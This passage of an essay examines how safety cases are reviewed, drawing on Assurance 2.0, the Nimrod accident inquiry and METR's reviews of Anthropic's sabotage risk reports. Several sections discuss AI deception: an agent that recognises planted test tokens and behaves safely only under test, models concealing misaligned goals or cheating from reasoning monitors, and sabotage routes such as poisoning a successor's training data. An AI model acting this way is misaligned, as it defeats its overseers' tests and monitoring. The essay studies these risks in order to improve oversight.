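The measures differ on whether the check or the expert's evidence is stronger. A reviewer who is already 90 per cent confident can't become much more confident, so the Keynes measure stays low however good the check is. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using several measures, partly because each makes the reviewer consider a different question. For Good's measure, the reviewer must estimate how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. That is the right question for the 1,000 tasks, because an agent that misuses real tokens but recognises planted ones would produce the same log as a safe agent.

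The same reasoning explains why reviewers should ask for different kinds of evidence. After 1,000 clean tasks, another 1,000 of the same kind would add very little, because reviewers would already expect them to be clean. A result that would be unlikely if the claim were false adds much more.

### Defeaters and residual doubts

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step that links them. In Assurance 2.0, a reviewer adds it to the diagram, attached to whatever it calls into question. Suppose a reviewer attaches the defeater "the agent can tell planted tokens from real ones" to the step from the log to the subclaim about other tokens. That subclaim and every claim above it immediately become "unsupported". The defeater shows a fault in the argument, but the agent may still be safe, so the claims do not become false.

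The developer must now investigate the defeater. It might refute it by showing that an earlier version of the agent, known to misuse real tokens, misused planted ones just as often. If the defeater is valid, the developer must revise the argument or the agent, unless it can show that the problem is too small to matter. Refuted defeaters stay in the file so that later reviewers with the same concern can read the answer.

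A residual doubt is one that the developer accepts without removing, and someone has to assess the risk it poses. Bloomfield and Rushby call a risk significant if a single doubt exceeds the threshold for concern, and the developer may not leave such a doubt as residual. Minor risks are each below the threshold but might exceed it together. For example, ten unresolved warnings from a code-analysis tool may be acceptable where 100 are not. A group of minor risks is manageable if its total stays below the threshold, and risks are negligible if even many of them would not matter. A finished safety case may contain only manageable and negligible risks.

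### Indefeasibility and frontier models

Assurance 2.0 requires the whole argument to be indefeasible. This means reviewers have considered and answered the credible objections thoroughly enough to be confident that none remains that would change the decision. They may still have doubts, provided they have identified them and judged that they do not matter. Developers and reviewers can stop once the argument meets this standard.

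Bloomfield and Rushby say that this kind of confidence requires "near-complete understanding" of how a system works, its hazards and how the design deals with them. They leave AI to other papers. Nobody understands a frontier model to that degree, because its developer designs the training process and then has to experiment to find out what the trained model does. An argument that goes through the hazards one by one also needs a side-claim that the list is complete. *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases*, a survey of researchers' views, gives three reasons why this is hard to assert, citing Goemans and colleagues, who wrote a template for a cybersecurity safety case: the models are opaque, their uses are open-ended and they can take a vast range of actions. New information also keeps appearing. If someone discovers a prompting method that brings out an ability the tests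 missed, a reviewer who relied on those tests has to reconsider.

A broad claim such as "this model will not cause a catastrophe" therefore cannot meet the standard at present, though a narrow claim about the software around a model sometimes can. Suppose the hosting provider deletes production data only after a named employee confirms the request on a separate device that the agent cannot reach. The argument then depends on conventional software and the employee, and very little on the agent's behavior. An anonymous expert in the survey also suggests that claims about the surrounding system may be easier to support than claims about the model. Relying on the surrounding system works less well when the harm comes from the model's answers, as when it helps someone plan a cyberattack, because filtering those answers requires interpreting their meaning, and the filter may be another model.

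Joshua Clymer, whose 2024 paper with colleagues introduced safety cases to frontier AI, would accept less than indefeasibility. He told the survey that careful developers might become more than 90 per cent confident that a superintelligent system is safe by trusting a modest system to assess the safety of a stronger one, which then assesses the next. But he did not expect that companies could offer high assurance against extinction-level threats for at least five years.

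### Eliminative argumentation

Other reviewers base the whole argument on doubt. In *Eliminative Induction* (2013), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein proposed that a claim deserves confidence only to the extent that people have identified reasons to doubt it and eliminated them. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, and its application to safety cases is now called eliminative argumentation. On this view, a successful test supports a claim only once someone has identified which doubt it removes.

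They distinguish three kinds of defeater, which cover the three things a reviewer can attack:

| Kind | What it attacks | Example for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | The agent used a stray token at a customer's site. |
| Undermining | The evidence | The developer tested an older version of the agent. |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | The agent knew that it was being tested. |

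Goodenough and colleagues use the example of a keypad on a medical device. The claim that its markings are unambiguous rests on an expert review and on logs with no user errors. The six most specific doubts about this claim include that the experts may have reviewed an older design and that the test users may have been atypical. The argument eliminates four of the six doubts. Goodenough and colleagues write this result as 4|6, read "four out of six", and warn that it is neither a fraction nor a probability. They care most about the two remaining doubts, which are that the users and the conditions of use may have been atypical.

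A count of doubts also depends on how hard people looked. A lazy reviewer who thinks of two doubts and eliminates both reports 2|2, which looks better than the 40|42 of a diligent reviewer who eliminates 40 out of 42. The verifier therefore has to read the list of doubts and consider who wrote it. Goodenough and colleagues concede that people can always raise further doubts and that in practice everyone stops at some point. Their method at least records the stopping point, so others can challenge it.

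Assurance 2.0 can accommodate this style with an "exact defeater", the direct negation of a claim. The developer attaches the defeater "the system is unsafe" to the top claim and tries to refute that defeater.

### Multiplying confidence through an argument

None of this gives a decision-maker a number for overall confidence. The obvious way to get one is to estimate confidence in each subclaim and combine the estimates. If a claim needs ten independent subclaims to be true, and a reviewer is 95 per cent confident in each, the reviewer can be only about 60 per cent confident in all ten (0.95 to the power of 10). To be 95 per cent confident in the claim, the reviewer would need to be about 99.5 per cent confident in each subclaim.

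If the subclaims may depend on one another, a more cautious method is to add up the doubts. Ten subclaims with 5 per cent doubt each give a total of 50 per cent, so confidence that all ten are true is at least 50 per cent. It could be as high as 95 per cent if the subclaims were always either all true or all false.

Both methods can score a case that ignores a hazard higher than one that deals with it. For example, if the developer deletes one of the ten subclaims, the product rises from 60 to 63 per cent. The arithmetic is meaningful only if someone has already checked that nothing is missing.

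### The counterexamples of Graydon and Holloway

Researchers have proposed many schemes that are more elaborate for quantifying confidence in a safety argument. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve for NASA. Five used Bayesian belief networks (diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another), six used theories that track belief and uncertainty separately, and one used weighted averages. Most proposers had supported their scheme with a single example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the answers stayed plausible. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve schemes.

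Zhao and colleagues gave an example in which a system was considered safe because its developers had eliminated each hazard on a list. The example assumed that reviewers were 85 per cent confident that the list was complete, and the scheme gave 89.460 per cent confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list to 0.01 per cent, meaning that a hazard was almost certainly missing, the result fell only to 86.404 per cent. In other schemes, many well-supported subclaims could hide one that was almost certainly false.

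Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody should recommend such techniques as part of the basis for releasing a critical system until they were better validated. They put the burden of proof on the proposers, who would need controlled experiments or historical studies to show that a technique's results can be trusted.

### When probabilities may be used

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply that the earlier schemes failed because they combined several tasks, and that reviewers should not have to rely on a calculation of confidence to detect a broken argument. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers may calculate probabilities only after they have dealt with all the defeaters and judged the argument logically sound. A reviewer who is almost certain that the list of hazards is incomplete would reject the argument before calculating any probabilities.

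They also withdrew their earlier advice to multiply confidences or add doubts. Those methods almost ignore the structure of the argument and give very low confidence figures for large cases. In the new method, the formula depends on why a claim has several subclaims. The table applies some of their formulas to three subclaims with confidences of 90, 85 and 80 per cent.

| Relation between the subclaims | Calculation | Result |
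|---|---|---|
| All needed, dependence unknown | Add the doubts | At least 55% |
| All needed, independent | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part of the problem | Take the average | 85% |
| Each supports the same claim, but they address largely the same doubts | Take the highest | 90% |
| Each supports the same claim in an independent way | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

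The same three estimates give anything from 55 to 99.7 per cent, and a developer has an obvious interest in using the last row. For example, the claim that the coding agent never uses another token is supported by two pieces of evidence, the log of 1,000 tasks and the hired team's failure. If a reviewer would be 80 per cent confident in the claim from the log alone and 70 per cent from the team's report alone, treating them as independent gives 94 per cent. But if the agent could tell that it was being tested, that alone would make both worthless, so the cautious figure is 80 per cent, the same as for the log alone.

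Bloomfield and Rushby use the numbers only to compare two arguments for the same system, to find weak places in an argument, and to decide how much assurance work a less dangerous system can do without. If a decision depends on a probability, such as a failure rate below one in a million, they want it stated in the top claim and supported by evidence and argument. This answers most of the counterexamples, but their reply consists of analysis and worked examples rather than the experiments Graydon and Holloway asked for. It also relies more on the judgement that an argument is sound, which is as open to error and bias as any other judgement.

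### Confidence in a frontier AI safety case

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied Assurance 2.0 to Goemans and colleagues' template for arguing that a model cannot give cyberattackers significant help. Because nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that do not exist yet, the template relies partly on monitoring after release. One claim is that the developer can detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days, allowing one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to withdraw the model.

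Barrett and colleagues counted seven components in this fragment that need a confidence estimate. Using figures made up for illustration, they got about 20 per cent confidence in the seven-day claim by multiplying the seven estimates, and zero by adding up the doubts. To reach 95 per cent confidence in the claim, they would need about 99.3 per cent confidence in each component. They thought this would be very hard to achieve, and the fragment is only a small part of the full case. A case with 100 such components would need about 99.95 per cent confidence in each to reach the same 95 per cent overall.

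They hoped that other argument structures might do better, for example several different arguments for the same claim. The later formulas allow this in general, but they do not improve the result for the seven-day claim. Bloomfield and Rushby reanalysed its three stages and found that each depends on the success of the one before, so multiplication is exactly right. The best response to the low result is to change the design. A developer that could withdraw the model automatically on detecting an attack, without waiting for a revised safety case, would remove a stage and the doubt it adds.

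Barrett and colleagues also found that the handling of residual doubts is circular. The developer monitors for new attacks because it cannot foresee them. If the monitoring might fail, the developer should assess the resulting risk under Assurance 2.0, but it cannot assess the harm from an attack it cannot foresee. They suggest arguing that society or the system could withstand such an attack, but do not develop the argument.

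To make the estimates less subjective, they tried a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates and then revise them after seeing one another's reasons. They used language models in place of the experts. Other people can rerun this procedure, which is an advantage over a panel of the developer's staff, but models with similar training may all make the same mistake in every run. Their firmest recommendation is that people from outside the company should help search for defeaters.

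### Does writing a safety case harm reasoning?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to safety cases altogether in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. He thinks asking researchers to argue that a model is safe would have "bad epistemic effects", meaning they would reason worse. The company would probably proceed even without a good case, so there would be pressure to make its case look as good as possible. He prefers a risk report, which gathers the evidence for and against danger, including incidents, broken commitments and interviews with employees. The report need not conclude how high the risk is, and independent experts should review it.

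Greenblatt considers the counterargument that developers should have to show that their systems are safe. When evidence is sparse, a company that cannot argue for safety would seem to have a reason to stop, but the same company could report "no compelling evidence of risk" and seem free to continue. He agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but expects them to respond with bad safety cases that provoke no strong reaction. He still wants developers to admit when they can no longer argue convincingly for safety, and perhaps to include a safety case in the risk report for others to criticise.

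Older industries have had the same argument. Haddon-Cave (2017), recalling his review of the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft, described a culture of "paper safety" and a recommendation to rename safety cases "risk cases". The Ministry of Defence rejected the new name, according to Feakins and colleagues. Renaming may not help much. One reader replied to Greenblatt that calling the document a risk report would hardly make its writers more willing to discuss extreme dangers.

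In *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases*, Clymer says that thinking about safety cases made him notice failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use, and led him to look for ways to contain them. He still agrees with Greenblatt that risk reports are the better framing for policy in the near term.

The best reply is to ask the writer to argue that the system is unsafe. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes how the software company adopted eliminative argumentation and gave this task to the engineer preparing a case, who was also asked to record every doubt. People tend to find what they are looking for, so an engineer looking for faults is more likely to find them. But this is a company's account of its own practice, and an employee may still hold back the worst doubts, which is why outside challengers matter. The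 method also doesn't address Greenblatt's other worry, that the company will release the system regardless of the case. A commenter on a forum copy of *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* points out that the situation is different if someone evaluates safety cases and can stop work when safety is in question. Greenblatt's objection is therefore stronger against cases that companies write for publication than against those where a verifier can refuse approval.

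### Justifying release or documenting development

Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older tradition of safety assurance, think Greenblatt's objection fairly describes what AI researchers have turned the safety case into. They argue that a case started at release is inadequate, and compare a frontier model to an aircraft engine. An engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and firing birds into it is one check among many.

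They want the safety case to build on risk management that begins before training. The developer would keep a hazard log, a running list of dangers and what it has done about each. For the danger that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the log might start with what the developer removed from the training data, then cover later training and safeguards, and end with the remaining risk and who accepted it. Their example case covers this danger and the danger that a model deceives its developers, and divides the controls for each into development, deployment and the period after release.

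AI researchers can reply that nobody can calculate how a change in training data affects a model's tendency to deceive, whereas an engineer can calculate how a thicker fan blade changes the damage a bird does to an engine. If so, a record of careful decisions is weak evidence about the finished model, and tests of that model may be the best evidence available. Feakins and colleagues partly agree, since they expect many of their field's quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI. The method they borrow for deciding when a risk is low enough is also hard to apply. It lets a developer stop when further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth, but they say human extinction would appear to have infinite severity, in which case no precaution would cost too much to require.

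A verifier needs the development record to interpret the tests. Suppose a coding agent misused planted tokens in an early trial, and the developer then trained it on hundreds of similar tasks until it stopped. The log of the final 1,000 tasks would be genuine and show no misuse, but perhaps only because the agent had learned to recognise planted tokens. The verifier would need an honest record of the training to discover this.

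## How safety-case review has worked in older industries

Nobody knows how often reviewers of safety cases catch an unsafe system. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, acknowledge the critics' point that safety cases lack robust evidence of their effectiveness as a form of regulation. Industries adopt them on "face validity", meaning that the method looks as though it should work. Most of what is known about reviews comes from accident inquiries. One of the most detailed concerns a British military aircraft that exploded about eighteen months after work on its safety case ended.

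### The Nimrod safety case

The Nimrod was a maritime patrol aircraft that the Royal Air Force had flown since 1969. On 2 September 2006, one of them, XV230, refuelled in mid-air during a mission over Afghanistan. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the crew received warnings of fire and smoke eleven minutes after refuelling and made their last radio call five minutes later. A Harrier pilot flying above then reported that the Nimrod had exploded. All 14 people on board died.

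Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated for the government and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and touched a very hot air pipe. This happened in a compartment that the crew could not reach and that had no fire protection. Engineers had created the danger in stages, by fitting the pipe in about 1969, extending the hot-air system in about 1979 and adding permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. If the fuel did overflow, nothing on the aircraft had broken. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* notes that the pipe and the overflow valve both operated as designed. Testing each part separately would have missed the danger, so someone had to examine how the parts could affect each other.

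Regulations introduced in September 2002 made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft, and work on the Nimrod's safety case had begun the year before. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the Nimrod review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

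BAE Systems listed the hot pipe as a hazard, which the summary reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* identifies as H73, a catastrophic fire risk. But the company never assessed H73 properly, and handed it over "open" (unresolved) and "unclassified" (without a risk grade). It left 40 per cent of all the hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified. It also missed how fuel could reach the pipe, although crews had already seen fuel escape from the valve during refuelling and run back into the fuselage.

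Other parts of the safety case described an aircraft that did not exist. The Military Aviation Authority lists these errors among others:

| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment. | The compartment had neither. |
| The hot pipe was in use only while the engines started. | It was routinely in use throughout the flight, to supply extra air conditioning. |
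| Insulation covered the pipe. | The insulation had gaps, some parts of the piping had none, and some of it was in poor condition. |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours. | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and operational aircraft had a leak every fortnight by 2006. |

A reviewer could have disproved the first statement by looking inside the compartment, the second by asking a flight engineer and the fourth by reading the maintenance records. But BAE Systems and the project team had not involved the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. Very few of them knew the safety case existed, and the complete file could be opened from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

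### How three organisations approved it

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards remained open or unclassified. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge, did not read the company's reports carefully, and failed to appoint a proper independent safety adviser to audit the case. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon". The team then graded the outstanding hazards itself, and rated H73 "tolerable".

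The team's leader later said that "improbable" had been too low a grade for an explosion in the compartment. Army Technology reports that he thought a higher grade would have led to further action. The maintenance records would have supported a higher grade at the time.

QinetiQ could have stopped this, since its job was to give the ministry an independent opinion. It never established its exact role, and it sent someone to the critical handover meeting without an adequate briefing. It then approved BAE Systems' work without reading any of the company's reports. Haddon-Cave called QinetiQ's approach "fundamentally lax and compliant". An adviser that approves work it hasn't read adds no evidence to the developer's own claims, but its signature makes the safety case look independently checked.

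He traced much of this to a shared assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which led people to see the safety case as paperwork about something they already knew. In November 2004, four months before the work ended, part of the hot-air system ruptured on another Nimrod. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, written by a former specialist at the Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator, notes that nobody considered what the rupture meant for the safety case. The ministry was also under heavy financial pressure. Its logistics organisation had a target of cutting costs by 20 per cent in five years, and a former senior officer told the review that by 2004 ambitious people had to be on top of their budgets rather than airworthiness, as they had been before.

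BAE Systems first responded that the cause of the Nimrod crash "will never finally be determined", and QinetiQ said it would seek to learn from the report, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Some doubt about the cause is reasonable, because most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could recover it. But whatever caused the fire, the compartment had no fire suppression system, and a reviewer could have discovered that in 2004.

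Haddon-Cave judged that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. That is easier to judge in hindsight, because in 2004 hazard H73 was one entry in a long list. But a reviewer did not need to know which entry would prove fatal to see that two-fifths of them were unresolved and withhold approval until they were closed.

### The offshore regime after Piper Alpha

Offshore oil operators may not run an installation in British waters until the safety regulator has accepted their safety case, under the 1992 regulations that followed Lord Cullen's inquiry into Piper Alpha. Cullen wanted the safety case to be how an operator "demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities", and part of a continuing dialogue with the regulator. The Nimrod project team, by contrast, ran the programme, wrote the last phase of the safety case and approved the result without having to convince anyone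 outside the programme.

That is a good reason to expect offshore reviews to work better, but it is based on their design rather than their results. The number of later disasters is a poor measure of success because disasters are rare. Suppose accidents as bad as Piper Alpha happened at random under the old rules, once every 30 years on average. Even if the new rules changed nothing, the industry would have a 37 per cent chance of going 30 years without one. The chance of having had none would fall to 5 per cent only after about 90 years.

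Less serious events, such as gas leaks, happen often enough to track, but a fall in leaks would not show that safety-case review had caused it. Around the time that review began, the government moved responsibility for offshore safety from its energy department to the HSE, and the recent disaster had changed companies' attitudes. To isolate the effect of safety cases, researchers would need a similar industry that changed its regulator and attitudes but did not adopt safety cases. The argument for the offshore regime therefore rests mainly on the judgement of people who know the industry.

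The HSE accepted that its own regime might have the same problems as the Nimrod's. In 2010 it set up a working group on the lessons of the Nimrod review and, according to Human Factors 101, asked the companies it regulated whether the same thing could happen to them.

British train operators had needed safety cases for several years when two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in London in 1999, killing 31 people. At Lord Cullen's inquiry, a former railway inspector, Major Holden, testified that auditors had "tended to chase paper trails" when they should have checked what was happening in practice. They seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Another inspector described safety cases written by outside consultants as completely ineffective. A system of formal acceptance can thus produce the same "paper safety" that Haddon-Cave found in the armed forces, where documents give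 an appearance of safety and take up effort that could have gone into actual safety.

The problem persisted after the ministry's post-Nimrod reforms. The Military Aviation Authority, an independent regulator formed in 2010, found in its audits that safety cases too often contained evidence but nothing connecting it to the claim. It commissioned a study, which reported in 2016, and then rewrote its guidance.

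### Two reviewers and three safety cases

Besides holding inquiries into reviews that failed, people can study safety-case review by giving reviewers a case and seeing what they find, but researchers have rarely done so. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues reported on three real safety cases. They chose these from eight public ones they had found, because people without specialist knowledge could follow the arguments. Two members of the team read each case separately, marked any reasoning they thought faulty, then compared notes and agreed on a final list.

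| Safety case | Part reviewed | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 9 pages of GSN diagrams | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 22 pages of prose | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing all European airspace as a whole | 2 pages of GSN diagrams | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

(Reviewer A marked a third passage in the waste case, but both reviewers later agreed that its reasoning was valid.)

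Many of the faults were obvious once someone had pointed them out. The first safety case gave four statements to support its claim that there was enough evidence that the design of flight-crew training was valid. Only one of them was about validity, and the others reported that various parts of the training had been specified. In the third, both reviewers noticed that the argument treated the whole airspace as safe if each region was safe, and ignored how controllers hand aircraft over from one region to the next.

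The reviewers' disagreement is the more worrying result. Some of it arose because the first safety case repeated one bad inference many times, and reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few. But even if the repeated inference counts as one fault, the reviewers found 15 different faults between them, and at most two of those were found by both. Each reviewer also marked two passages as ambiguous or misleading, with no overlap. A verifier who had hired only one of them would have missed many of the faults, and nobody knows how many both reviewers missed.

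Two readers are too few to show how well reviewers perform in general. They were also testing their own team's hypothesis that fallacies are common, and they had no expertise in air traffic or nuclear waste. An expert might have dismissed some of their objections and raised others. Two of the safety cases were preliminary. Above all, Greenwell and colleagues examined the form of the arguments and did not assess whether the systems were safe. A safe system can have a badly argued safety case, and a valid argument can rest on a false premise, such as the existence of a fire suppression system.

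They then compiled a list of 33 kinds of fallacy for reviewers to look for. They left out malicious fallacies because they assumed that safety arguments contain no wilful deception, and wishful thinking because they considered it very unlikely to appear explicitly. A checklist like this would help with the flight-crew training argument, but it would not have alerted the Nimrod team that its supplier was concealing unfinished work.

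### Diagrams and formal notation

In Greenwell and colleagues' sample of three safety cases, reviewers found by far the fewest fallacies in the one written in prose. This does not show that diagrams make arguments worse, because the cases also had different authors, subjects and degrees of completion. The reviewers may have found it easier to spot a bad inference in a diagram, where each step has its own box.

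Researchers could separate these explanations by planting known flaws in one argument and writing it out in prose, as a diagram and in formal logic. They would then assign reviewers to the versions at random and count how many flaws each group found and how many sound steps it wrongly rejected. Experiments have not yet settled whether formal notation improves reviews enough to be worth using. A computer can check a formal argument for circular reasoning or a missing premise. But two-thirds of the faults in the first air-traffic case involved irrelevant evidence or conclusions, and spotting those usually requires knowing what the words mean. Formal logic also limits who can read the argument, and may exclude the mechanics who know how often the couplings leak.

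Experienced people have warned that drawing an argument as a diagram does not by itself make it clear. Haddon-Cave had seen GSN diagrams that were yards long, and warned of "a false comfort in complexity". Tim Kelly of the University of York, one of the main developers of GSN, listed "the illusion of pictures" among seven traps in his 2008 article *Are Safety Cases Working?*. He thought elaborate coloured diagrams could dazzle their makers as well as their readers. These warnings come from practice, and nobody has measured how large the effect is.

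### Leveson's argument about confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that the trouble starts with the task a safety case sets its author. Her argument has roughly these steps:

1. The author of a safety case sets out to show that the system is safe.
2. Confirmation bias leads people with such an aim to favour evidence that supports it.
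3. The author is therefore likely to produce a persuasive argument even when the system is unsafe.
4. Engineers find hazards by looking for ways in which the system could be unsafe, so they should be given that task instead.

A reviewer who starts from the author's argument sees the evidence that the author selected, and may come to share the author's confidence. If that happens, the reviewer's approval is not an independent check.

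Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid offered a way to weaken the first step. In advice that Haddon-Cave endorsed, they said a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and indicate where more work is needed, because no system is absolutely safe. An author then has to list the risks before arguing that they are controlled. This does not remove the bias, since an author can be just as eager to show that every risk is under control. The Nimrod's safety case listed hazards, and the project team still found a way to call H73 tolerable.

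The second step is the least controversial. Haddon-Cave independently described military safety cases as "self-fulfilling prophesies" that argued an aircraft was safe when they should have examined why hazards might make it unsafe. The Nimrod fits Leveson's account well, though bias cannot explain everything, because BAE Systems knew it had left hazards open and chose not to disclose how many.

Habli and colleagues answer the third step by distinguishing the safety case from the document. They describe a safety case as a shared way of thinking about risk that encourages people to examine it continually and openly, and say it becomes bureaucracy when an organisation adopts the paperwork without the thinking. Feakins and colleagues similarly attribute paper safety to doing safety cases incorrectly. Haddon-Cave also called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, and wanted to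 reform them rather than abolish them.

This reply is fair for the Nimrod, where the adviser approved reports it had not read, a failure that can be recognized without a theory of bias. But the reply can't be tested if its defenders can call any safety case improper after an accident. They would have to state in advance what a proper safety case requires, then show that systems with proper ones have fewer accidents or that their reviewers find more faults. Leveson's argument identifies a real danger, but it also lacks the comparison needed to show that another form of regulation suffers from it less. A company seeking approval under fixed rules also wants to pass, and its engineers may be just as quick to see compliance as engineers preparing a safety case are to see safety.

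Kelly saw assembling an argument and attacking one as different skills. He thought an organisation needs both, and that the second was too often missing. According to the Military Aviation Authority's summary of his article, the health of the whole regime depends on someone who challenges the claims and assumptions objectively. Recording defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, serves the same purpose.

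### What effective reviewers do

Kelly described another way a reviewer can miss problems like those in the Nimrod safety case. An author writes that "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and cites the hazard log as evidence. The diagram looks complete, but a reviewer who doesn't open the log has checked only that the author cited one. A reviewer who opened the Nimrod's log would have found hundreds of words about unresolved issues, including hazard H73.

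Ministry staff did much better in September 2010, when they were checking BAE Systems' safety case for the aircraft that was to replace the Nimrod fleet. According to a ministry summary written that week, they had found a small section of uninsulated hot-air pipe in an area that also contained fuel pipes. This broke the design rules and resembled the flaw that had destroyed XV230. The discovery shows that a review can find a dangerous flaw when it compares the safety case with the aircraft. But the staff knew what to look for because 14 people had already died, so reviewers might still miss an unfamiliar hazard.

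For an unfamiliar hazard, a reviewer must look for evidence that the author had no reason to include. In 2004 that meant asking maintainers about leaks and crews how they used the hot-air system, and checking whether the November rupture contradicted anything in the file. Greenwell and colleagues' results suggest giving this job to several people who work separately, because two careful readers of the same nine pages found mostly different faults.

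A reviewer who finds a fault must also be able to hold up approval. If QinetiQ had read the reports and objected, the decision would still have belonged to a project team that wanted the task finished. An offshore regulator can refuse to accept a safety case, and the operator then has to fix the problem or stop. The railway evidence shows that this power achieves little if auditors look only at paperwork, so reviewers still need the other two habits.

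This evidence comes mostly from studying failures. When a reviewer makes a developer correct a dangerous fault, there is usually no accident or public inquiry, so successes are much harder to count. A regulator could improve the evidence cheaply by recording every fault its reviewers find, how they found it and what the developer changed. It could also occasionally give reviewers a safety case with known faults to see how many they miss.

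## What outside reviewers of frontier AI safety cases were shown and found

At least one reviewer of frontier AI systems, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), publishes the faults it finds and what the developer changed in response. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has reviewed a series of risk reports by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although companies give it free access to their models.

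Anthropic's risk reports are in effect safety cases, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic presented the first of them as one in a talk called *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. (A model is misaligned if it pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend.)

### October 2025: a checklist and a corrected answer

That first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), put the risk that Anthropic's deployed models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions at "very low, but not fully negligible". The case for Claude Opus 4, the main model concerned, rested on three general claims: the model was unreliable at complex tasks taking more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across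 conversations. The report then considered nine routes to catastrophe, such as the model poisoning the training data of its successors.

Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft of its sabotage risk report, a critique by an internal team and samples of its test data. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also reproduces an "assurance checklist" of ten assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. The assumptions included that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability and that Anthropic was not withholding information researchers would consider essential. An outsider has little other way to learn these things, so the answers are what auditors call representations. Anthropic's answers remain confidential.

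One assumption concerned the reasoning that Opus 4 can write out before it answers, which people and programs at Anthropic check for signs of bad intent. If training penalises the model whenever this reasoning mentions cheating, the model may learn to stop mentioning it but continue to cheat, which would make the reasoning misleading. Anthropic first answered that the training pressure on the reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

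The correction was relevant to METR's main disagreement with the report. Anthropic had argued that a deceptive Opus 4 would have to work out how to hide its motives without writing anything down, and that it probably couldn't. METR replied that hiding a goal, or recognising a test, might be simple enough for a model to learn without any written reasoning, especially under this kind of pressure. It still considered this unlikely in Opus 4, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities. METR graded 16 claims, agreeing with 14 and "mostly" agreeing with two. It had raised 23 issues in an earlier draft of its review, six of them significant. Anthropic dealt with many of these, and the published version has 12, three of them significant.

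METR also tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately, but METR had completed only one interview by publication, and it revealed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak test because, if one in five relevant employees knew something that contradicted the checklist, it would have only a 20 per cent chance of reaching such a person. Ten interviews would have an 89 per cent chance. The follow-up question was a better check because Anthropic went back to its own records to answer it. METR had to take other answers on trust, including an estimate of the increase in effective computing power from an earlier model to Opus 4.

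### March 2026: weak subclaims and weeks of public use

Anthropic's next report made nearly the same claim for a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again saw the unredacted text and the internal critique, and it asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Of 15 claims, it agreed with nine, mostly agreed with five and was uncertain about one. The uncertain claim was that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

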